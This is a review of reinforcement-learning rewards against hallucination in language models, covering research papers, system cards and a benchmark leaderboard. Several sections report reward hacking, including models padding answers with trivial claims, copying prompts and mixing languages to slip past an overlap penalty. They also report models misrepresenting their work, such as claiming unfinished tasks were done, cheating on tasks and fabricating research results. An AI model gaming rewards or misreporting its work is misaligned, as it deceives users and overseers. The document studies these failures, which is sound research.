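This binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a right answer, whereas the binary rewards that TruthRL was compared with gave it the same score as a wrong answer. In a group of four responses with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the correct answer and the abstention each have an advantage of +1, and each wrong answer has −1. Abstaining always earns 1, so the reward never favours answering over abstaining, and the drift penalty has to keep the model from abstaining on everything. It helps that the reward gives GRPO no training signal when every response to a question earns 1, so it doesn't push the model to abstain on questions it reliably gets right.

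The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. PopQA contains short questions about people, places and works, and GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. VeriScore, the reward in the third row, is the share of an answer's claims that retrieved documents support.

| Training | Biographies: false claims | WildHalu: false claims | PopQA: wrong answers | GPQA: wrong answers | AlpacaEval |
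|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

The hallucination rate is the share of all claims that are false in long answers, and the share of all questions answered falsely in short ones. When training rewarded general quality without a fact-check, the share of false claims in biographies rose to 80.4%.

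After training with the binary reward, the model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong. On PopQA, wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points, while right answers fell by about two, from 20% to 18% of all questions. On GPQA, wrong answers fell by 22 points, while right answers fell by about five, from 49% to 44%.

When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the trained model answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, about the same as before training. Comparing these figures with the share of questions it answered correctly when it could decline suggests that it would have got only about 5% of the declined PopQA questions and 17% of the declined GPQA questions right. The GPQA estimate must be rough, because random guessing would do better.

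In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The test counted a claim as correct only if documents supported it, and used a different judge from the one in training. So the model can't have improved just by switching to made-up claims that no document contradicts.

In one experiment with a drift penalty of β = 0.001, the model still learned from this reward to give very short, uninformative answers. Tripling β prevented this. The 8B model in the table trained at 0.001 without the same problem, so the safe value seems to vary between models.

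Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that the reward works because it is binary and scores the whole answer. When they instead rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model added correct but less relevant statements. When they had the same judge rate factuality from 0 to 10, the model adopted styles that the judge overrated. These comparisons support the argument, but the evidence that the model kept its general ability is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10% and then reported results on those same benchmarks.

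### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give partial credit and try to close each loophole with a separate term:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

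F/(T + 1) is close to claim precision. It gives the model an incentive to say less, which the logarithm offsets by rewarding detail, with each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. Of the two biographies in the discussion of FactTune, the long one had 18 supported claims out of 24 and the short one had 9 out of 10. The precision term is higher for the short one (0.82 against 0.72), and the logarithm is higher for the long one (2.94 against 2.30). The long one scores higher overall if λ is above about 0.15, assuming B is the same for both.

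A model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every prompt would score well on both of these terms. B is meant to prevent this, along with milder cases such as the reply about immigration law. However, B can only be 0 or 1, so an answer that would lose the comparison anyway gets no further penalty for including irrelevant facts.

This reward is also slow to compute. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, too long when training needs scores for thousands of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. They kept the original program for the final tests to guard against overfitting, but this is only a partial safeguard because both versions check claims in much the same way.

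Averaged over the six test sets, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims rose by 23%, with no loss of helpfulness according to the judge. Since SFT and DPO had already achieved nearly all of the gain in precision, the new reward mainly added detail (about 29 supported claims per answer, up from 25.7) and restored the helpfulness that DPO had lost. The relevance term may not fully prevent filler claims, since Amatya and colleagues encountered them when they tried to reproduce the method.

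### Baichuan-M3: padding, caution and a delayed penalty

Baichuan-M3 is a medical model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Baichuan. Its predecessor was trained on a task score, which a judge assigned by comparing each answer with a checklist of what good medical advice should contain. Once that model met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, and these details were more likely to be wrong.

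A simple way to penalise false claims is to subtract their share from the task score. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can exploit this. It can pad its answers with true but trivial statements. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten such statements lowers the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting either error. The model can also become too cautious, shortening its answers and avoiding difficult reasoning.

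Against padding, the researchers group claims that mean the same thing and count each group once. They then weight the claims:

factuality score = − (total weight of refuted or uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

A claim's weight is its similarity to the sentence it most resembles in the answer, measured by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The weights are meant to penalise errors in the main diagnosis more than errors in passing remarks. But similarity is a doubtful measure of importance, because a trivial statement in a sentence of its own matches that sentence almost perfectly and gets a high weight. The grouping therefore probably discourages padding more than the weights do.

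Against excessive caution, the penalty takes effect only when an answer is already good:

reward = task score + g × factuality score, where g = σ( 10 × (task score − 0.85) / 0.2 )

The task score runs from 0 to 1. At 0.75, g is less than 0.01 and errors barely reduce the total score. At 0.85, g is 0.5, and at 0.95 it is 0.99. This lets the model learn medicine before mistakes are penalised heavily, but an answer with a higher task score can also get a lower total. If a fifth of the weighted claims are bad, an answer with a task score of 0.80 gets a total of 0.78, while one with a task score of 0.95 gets 0.75. The effect nearly disappears when fewer than about 8% of claims are bad, which was roughly the model's rate without the penalty.

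| Model | HealthBench (medical advice) | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality score | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The percentages are shares of all claims. The method cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, and lowered task performance by about one point. The paper's headline hallucination rate of 3.5% counts each uncertain claim as half an error. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucination by about as much as the delayed penalty but lowered the HealthBench score much more, which supports using the delayed penalty.

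Dou and colleagues also compared the model's claims with what it seemed to believe when they probed it. They conclude that most of the remaining false claims are honest errors, but only 44.9% of the refuted claims were consistent with the model's beliefs.

The fact-check in training was less thorough than the one in the tests. To save time, the system used a small model to extract claims, which found 73% of those that GPT-5 found. It also reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar wording. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this can confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage, a worrying mistake in medicine. The final tests used GPT-5 to extract claims and ran a new search for each one.

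### INS-S1: each penalty led to another

The clearest record of a model working around its penalties comes from INS-S1, an insurance model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, based the reward on HHEM, a classifier from the company Vectara that judges whether a source text supports a piece of writing. They went through four versions:

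1. The reward penalised content that the source did not support. The model began to copy its prompt word for word.
2. They added a penalty for sharing too many word sequences with the prompt. The model mixed Chinese and English, which seemed to get it past the overlap check.
3. They required a consistent language. The model fell into repetitive sentence patterns.
4. They added a penalty for repetitive patterns, and this was the final version.

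The first version naturally encourages copying, since a source always supports its own words. Dial BeInfo's largest model also drifted towards copying under ordinary fine-tuning. Each later penalty blocked a specific behaviour the researchers had noticed, so any fault they missed would have gone unpenalised.

After training, the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated in 0.6% of its summaries, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3 32B, the model it was built from. A summary counts as a hallucination if its source does not fully support it, so these rates measure faithfulness to a source and are weak evidence about questions answered from memory. The reward was also based on the HHEM classifier, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

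The improvement was smaller in a blind comparison on real customer queries. Zhu and colleagues found a factuality rate of 92.5% for the larger INS-S1 model and 89.6% for a general model of the same size, after both had received the same kind of business fine-tuning. INS-S1 therefore gave about 28% fewer non-factual answers, compared with a 79% reduction on the HHEM test. The two tests used different models, tasks and judges, so their results are not directly comparable.

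### Unsupported steps behind correct answers

A reasoning model can misread a passage, write several false sentences about it and still arrive at the right answer. Rewarding the answer then reinforces the false sentences too. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, February 2026) and *FaithRL: Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) address this by judging each step, and both call their method FaithRL. Both count a step as faithful if the supplied text supports it, whether or not that step actually helped produce the answer.

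Nie and colleagues first measured how common the problem is in small models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6.0% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. This standard is harsh for long chains, since a single unsupported sentence fails the whole chain. When the researchers checked only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, 39.1% of the chains passed.

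They then tracked this model while it trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Its answers became more faithful to the articles, but its reasoning became less so. In two other small models, even the answers became less faithful on average:

| Model | Untrained: faithful answers / accuracy | Answer-only reward | *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% / 44.9 | 77.3% / 38.7 | 79.8% / 62.3 |
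| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.3% / 60.2 | 80.0% / 63.7 | 83.5% / 65.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% / 69.3 | 81.8% / 69.9 | 91.5% / 73.7 |

The figures are averages over five question sets that supply a text. Accuracy is word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* uses a step reward that gives every sentence of the reasoning −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, HHEM checks each sentence against the text, and the sentence gets +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. The model soon learned to exploit this by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. The researchers therefore deduct 0.2 each time a sentence closely repeats an earlier one, up to a maximum of 1, and add a further penalty for repeated phrases.

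When HHEM flags a sentence, the method also cuts the reasoning chain just before it and has the model continue again from there. GRPO then compares the original and new continuations. Because both share the text before the cut, the difference in reward applies to what follows it. For the DeepSeek model, the new continuation scored higher in 83% of cases.

These second attempts seem to matter more than the step scores. Without them, 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were faithful, hardly better than before training and ten points lower than with the answer-only reward. With the full method, the share of unsupported sentences in reasoning chains that led to right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3 1.7B.

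Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions that targeted each false step, to show that bad reasoning behind a right answer does harm. The untrained DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. This figure is inflated because, of five questions per case, the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors. On the same kind of questions, the model gave faithful answers 40.5% of the time before training, 52.9% after training with the answer-only reward, and 65.5% with the step-level method. So the answer-only reward made the reasoning worse without making the model easier to mislead.

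Gui and colleagues combine a step check with a reward for abstaining. They first measure how often the untrained model is right (x₀) and how often it hallucinates (y₀), as shares of all questions. Then

reward = y₀ for a correct answer, 0 for declining a question that has an answer, −x₀ for a hallucinated answer

Some of the questions lack a document needed to answer them, and declining those counts as correct. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, answering is better than declining when the model's chance of being right is above x₀/(x₀ + y₀), where x₀ and y₀ are its starting rates of correct and hallucinated responses. On MuSiQue, the training task, Llama 3.1 8B started with 54.1% right and 32.8% hallucinated, which gives a threshold of 62%. The threshold is 78% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which hallucinated less. A model that starts out more reliable therefore has to be surer before it answers.

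A verifier then checks whether each step relies only on the documents needed for the answer. The two methods treat the results differently. In the table, a right answer for *FaithRL* is one that scores above its group's average.

| Step | *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* | *FaithRL* |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, right answer | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Unsupported, right answer | Penalised | Ignored |
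| Supported, wrong answer | Penalised | Ignored |
| Unsupported, wrong answer | Penalised | Penalised |

Ignoring supported steps in a wrong answer seems fairer, because a model can read the text correctly several times before making a mistake. But *FaithRL* does not discourage an unsupported step that precedes a right answer.

During training, the share of faithful steps in Qwen's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It did not improve meaningfully with plain GRPO or with TruthRL's reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* also reports that rewarding answers does not teach faithful reasoning, but in its experiments faithfulness declined. The papers used models of different sizes and defined a faithful step differently, so it is unclear how often an answer-only reward makes reasoning worse.

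The next table shows results as shares of all questions, averaged over three question sets that require combining several documents. "Declined" covers only questions that had an answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / hallucinated / declined | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / hallucinated / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 62.3 / 30.4 / 7.3 | 67.8 / 16.2 / 16.0 |
| GRPO, answer-only reward | 80.7 / 16.1 / 3.2 | 82.8 / 14.4 / 2.8 |
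| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 / 5.7 | 82.2 / 9.3 / 8.5 |
| *FaithRL* | 84.3 / 9.8 / 5.9 | 82.4 / 7.3 / 10.3 |

For Qwen, most of the reduction in hallucinated answers came from the reward for abstaining. On its own, that reward lowered hallucinated answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, but it lowered correct answers from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding the step check reduced hallucinated answers to 7.3% and recovered nearly all of the lost correct answers. The step check alone lowered the hallucination rate to 12.0%.

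The gains also carried over to school mathematics, where the model's accuracy was 14.6 points higher than with plain GRPO. But the method needs training questions labelled with the documents the answer depends on, and most real conversations don't have such labels.

Automatic judges both supply the step rewards and measure most of the results. Nie and colleagues had people check 200 of the DeepSeek model's responses sentence by sentence. Measured against those labels, HHEM detected unsupported sentences with a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. Qwen3 1.7B gave faithful answers 91.5% of the time when HHEM was the judge during training, but 83.4% of the time when Qwen3 8B was, which was lower than before training.

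## GPT-5 and its successors: results in deployed models

Most experiments on hallucination use small open models and change one part of the training at a time. Most people use commercial models, whose developers publish test results but few details of the training. OpenAI disclosed a little more than usual about GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. GPT-5 combines a fast model (gpt-5-main), a slower reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chooses between them, with smaller "mini" versions as backups.

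### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists two aims for training against factual errors. ChatGPT can search the web by default, so OpenAI trained the models to browse effectively for current information. Many requests from developers' own software come without browsing, so OpenAI also trained the models to make fewer errors when answering from memory. The card does not describe the reward for either aim, though it says that for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), OpenAI scored responses and used the score as a reward.

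OpenAI was more specific about tasks that cannot be done. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, or to have finished work it had not finished. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because a bluff that gets past a fallible grader earns a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them:

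- coding tasks with an obstacle, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish
- questions that required a tool such as web search, with the tool disabled or returning error codes
- requests with something important removed, such as a question about an image that was not there

Shi and colleagues did something similar by mixing unsolvable problems into mathematics training. In both cases the model can find the fault by reading the prompt or the tool's output, so the reward does not necessarily teach it to decline factual questions.

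### Fewer false claims on ChatGPT traffic

To measure factual errors, OpenAI had its models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. Another language model with web access then checked the claims. OpenAI published these results:

| Model | False claims, share of all claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
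| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These figures imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 false claims per answer, compared with 1.1 for o3, but also made half a correct claim fewer. The trade-off was worse for the fast model, gpt-5-main, which lost more than two correct claims relative to GPT-4o for each false claim it avoided.

The grader is a weak point because human checkers disagreed with it on 25% of claims, a larger share than any of the error rates it measured. However, OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the checkers had missed.

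OpenAI also tested long answers on public prompts, including requests for biographies. o3 graded these answers by listing the claims in each one and looking them up in batches of ten. By this count, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with and without browsing.

The results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, look quite different. The models had no web access. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

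| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |

The small reasoning model gave about a third as many wrong answers as its predecessor, o4-mini, while its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower. OpenAI later used this pair to illustrate the value of abstaining, but it is the most favourable pair in the table. When gpt-5-thinking did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 89% of the time instead of declining. Whatever reduced its errors in long answers did not make it much more likely to decline short questions.

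### Admitting that a task is impossible

OpenAI then tested the behaviour it had rewarded. It counted an answer as deceptive if the answer misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: deceptive answers | 17% | 47% |
| Broken browsing tools: deceptive answers | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive answers | 9% | 87% |
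| AbstentionBench: failed to decline when it should have | 47% | 56% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, and failures on them fell by 64%, 82% and 90%. Failures fell by only 16% on AbstentionBench, which contains many kinds of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions. The effect of the training seems to have carried over only slightly to less familiar questions. OpenAI did not report how often either model declined AbstentionBench questions that it should have answered, so part of the 16% drop could come from the model declining more questions in general.

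### Why the comparisons do not isolate the reward

None of these figures isolates the effect of the reward. GPT-5 was also a new model with new training data, and OpenAI had trained it to browse better. Any of these changes could reduce false claims on ChatGPT traffic, and turning browsing off removes only one of them. OpenAI did not publish results for a GPT-5 trained without the reward, which would be needed to measure the reward's effect.

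The fall from 87% to 9% on the missing-image test is the result most likely to be a direct effect of the reward. The fall is very large, and greater factual knowledge can't explain it, because the model never received the image it was asked to describe. Better attention to instructions could still explain some of it. The lower rate of false claims in ordinary conversations is much harder to attribute, because OpenAI never disclosed whether its training penalised false claims.

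### Why pretraining produces errors

A month after GPT-5, OpenAI published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper written with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, only if known. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong.

The first half of the argument is that pretraining would produce such errors even if every document in the training text were true. It compares writing with an easier job, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly is giving too much probability to errors,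 so it will also write them:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of wrong ones. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. When V/E and δ are both small, a model that mislabels 10% of statements will get at least about 20% of what it writes wrong.

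Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing's method uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much of a further sample would be new. Here it suggests that about 20% of further birthday mentions would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model will state dates for them as readily as the training text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The paper proves that the error rate on such facts is at least about the share of one-off mentions.

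Models also make errors because of their own limitations. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on each of ten tries, partly because it processes text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and gets the correct count of one. A better model can fix that kind of error, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

The proof covers only models that are calibrated in this sense, as models tend to be straight after pretraining. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but avoiding all errors would make it badly calibrated as a model of text.

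### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when unsure, but the second half of the paper argues that hallucinations persist because of how benchmarks are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. On nearly all of these tests, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that declines, so developers who want a high leaderboard rank will prefer models that guess.

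Researchers had long proposed penalties for wrong answers, mostly in specialised hallucination tests. The paper proposes adding them to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and stating the required confidence in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does best when the penalty is light, and one that often declines to answer does best when it is heavy, so no imperfect model is best for every purpose. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to each confidence threshold, and an evaluator can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. Some Indian entrance exams already have a stated penalty for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

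The claim about scoring follows from simple arithmetic, and experiments support it, since models trained with binary rewards almost stopped declining to answer. The claim about developers is harder to test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives no evidence that leaderboards shaped the training of any particular model, and OpenAI grants in its post about the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI's small reasoning model also shows that a developer can accept a slightly lower accuracy score in return for far fewer errors.

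In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training destroys calibration because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That can't be the only cause, because Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were already rising during supervised fine-tuning, before any such penalty.

### How others took up the argument

Some press coverage reversed the paper's conclusion about whether hallucinations are inevitable. The Decoder, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, although the article goes on to describe the proposed scoring. OpenAI's post lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions, because a model can abstain.

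*Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the framework, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, which is closer to a failure of source faithfulness than of factuality. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many mistakes, which should push error rates above the paper's minimum. The paper also acknowledges that its three grades ignore how serious an error is, and that in the theory's basic form a biography with one false claim counts the same as one with twenty.

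Testers have begun to change their scoring. Jackson and colleagues argued in November 2025 that most benchmarks reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence. They proposed a separate test, AA-Omniscience. Adding a separate test is not enough, according to the OpenAI paper, but Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in the overall index it uses to rank models. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on a low hallucination rate.

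These weights discourage guessing quite strongly. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, a quarter incorrectly and leaves the rest unanswered, attempting one more raises its expected index score only if its answer is more than about 67% likely to be right. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which only correct answers count, so a wrong guess does not lower the score.

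### OpenAI's model cards in 2026

OpenAI's later system cards report on factuality mostly by comparing each model with the one before. GPT-5.5 is the baseline for GPT-5.6, a family released in July 2026 whose largest model is Sol. One test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol made slightly fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error much less often.

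A test made up of conversations in which earlier models made flagged errors probably overstates a new model's improvement. If the older model in the comparison made some of those errors, the test is biased against it.

OpenAI also simulated Sol's release by having it rewrite the last reply in past GPT-5.5 conversations, then labelled the new replies automatically. Concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and misrepresentation of finished work by about 30%. Some other faults increased, apparently including fabricated facts, which OpenAI describes as very rare and hard for its judge to label precisely.

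The results were worse in coding work inside OpenAI, where Sol more often took serious actions that users had not wanted. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, according to OpenAI's monitoring system, Sol deliberately edited a research draft to state falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. A year earlier, OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting this kind of failure. OpenAI suspects that Sol's behaviour is partly due to its greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings.

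In August OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's fast default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with updated versions of Sol and the smaller Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, covers three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy questions, conversations with flagged errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's was more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. The July card had reported only a slight improvement over GPT-5.5. The two cards cover different versions of Sol and some different prompts, but the difference in baseline probably explains much of the contrast.

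OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on flagged conversations, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. In a test where search was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately hard cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

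OpenAI attributes Astra's better general behaviour to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, which penalised cheating. It does not describe a reward or penalty for factual claims.

### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

AA-Omniscience covers models from many companies, so it allows comparisons that developers' own cards do not. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions that models answer without tools. The hallucination rate is still the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, and partial answers count as neither right nor wrong.

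Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those that it answered wrongly, is about 57%. Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November and, in October, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

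Only Fable 5.2 exceeds 77% accuracy on the leaderboard, which sets a lower limit on the share of questions the other models answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is an upper limit on that share. The last column below is calculated from these limits.

| Model | Effort setting | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | At least 13% |
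| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% | About 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | At least 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | At most 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | At most 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | At most 4% |

Fable 5.2 therefore guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it still has the best net score because there are so few of those questions. The two Gemini models give fewer wrong answers overall. Fable may be the better choice for someone who mainly needs answers, while someone who can't check them may prefer a Gemini model. Carbon's rate nearly triples between its two effort settings, so a rate reported without the setting means little.

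A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues. OpenAI had suggested in its post that it may be easier for a small model to identify its limits. For example, a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with limited ability has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

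The ranking has changed a good deal in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten months after OpenAI published a paper urging the field to stop rewarding guesses, its leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still guessing on almost every question it couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its hallucination rate at 92%. The rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Both models were tested at maximum effort.

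Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the older rates cannot be compared with the newer ones. The rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore does not show that the newer model guesses more.

The scores also don't show how any of these models learned to decline. A three-way reward, fine-tuning on refusals or a standing instruction to be cautious could each produce a low hallucination rate. Google disclosed nothing about Gemini 3 Pro's training methods, and OpenAI does not explain the fall from 92% to 51% in its card for Astra.

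## An independent repetition of five methods

Outsiders can repeat a published method if its developers release enough code and data, but they can't repeat OpenAI's or Google's training. Amatya and colleagues repeated five published methods in October 2026. They first rebuilt each one in its original setup, then trained all five on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and compared them on the same tests. No method reproduced in full, and none did substantially better on the shared tests than the model without the added training. Shortcuts in the repetition probably caused some of these failures.

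The five methods are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the claim-by-claim reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO.

### FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, use an automatic fact-check to label whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. A sentence counts as good only if the check supports every claim in it. They train on these labels directly, so they don't need pairs of answers. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, claim precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, but claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135.

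In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train reasoning models with GRPO. A right answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, but a wrong answer regains some credit if its reasoning contains facts that Wikipedia supports. Ignoring that credit, an answer with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ask the model each training question six times. They sort the questions into four states by whether any answer was right and whether the answers agreed, and add a description of the state to the prompt. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer 1 point if it is correct, plus an amount that depends on the question's state. As the formula is written, that amount is the same for every answer to a question, so a refusal earns no more than a wrong guess.

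### Rebuilding each method in its own setup

FactAlign's main score, F1@K, combines claim precision P with a measure of how much the answer covers:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(1, S/K)

S is the number of supported claims, and K is the number that counts as full coverage. FactAlign uses K = 100. The published changes for FactAlign's released model and for FactGRPO are calculated from the scores in their papers.

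| Method | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lead over standard training in biography precision | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released model | Change in F1@100 | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model | Attempted accuracy on SimpleQA | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
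| FactGRPO | Change in biography precision | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
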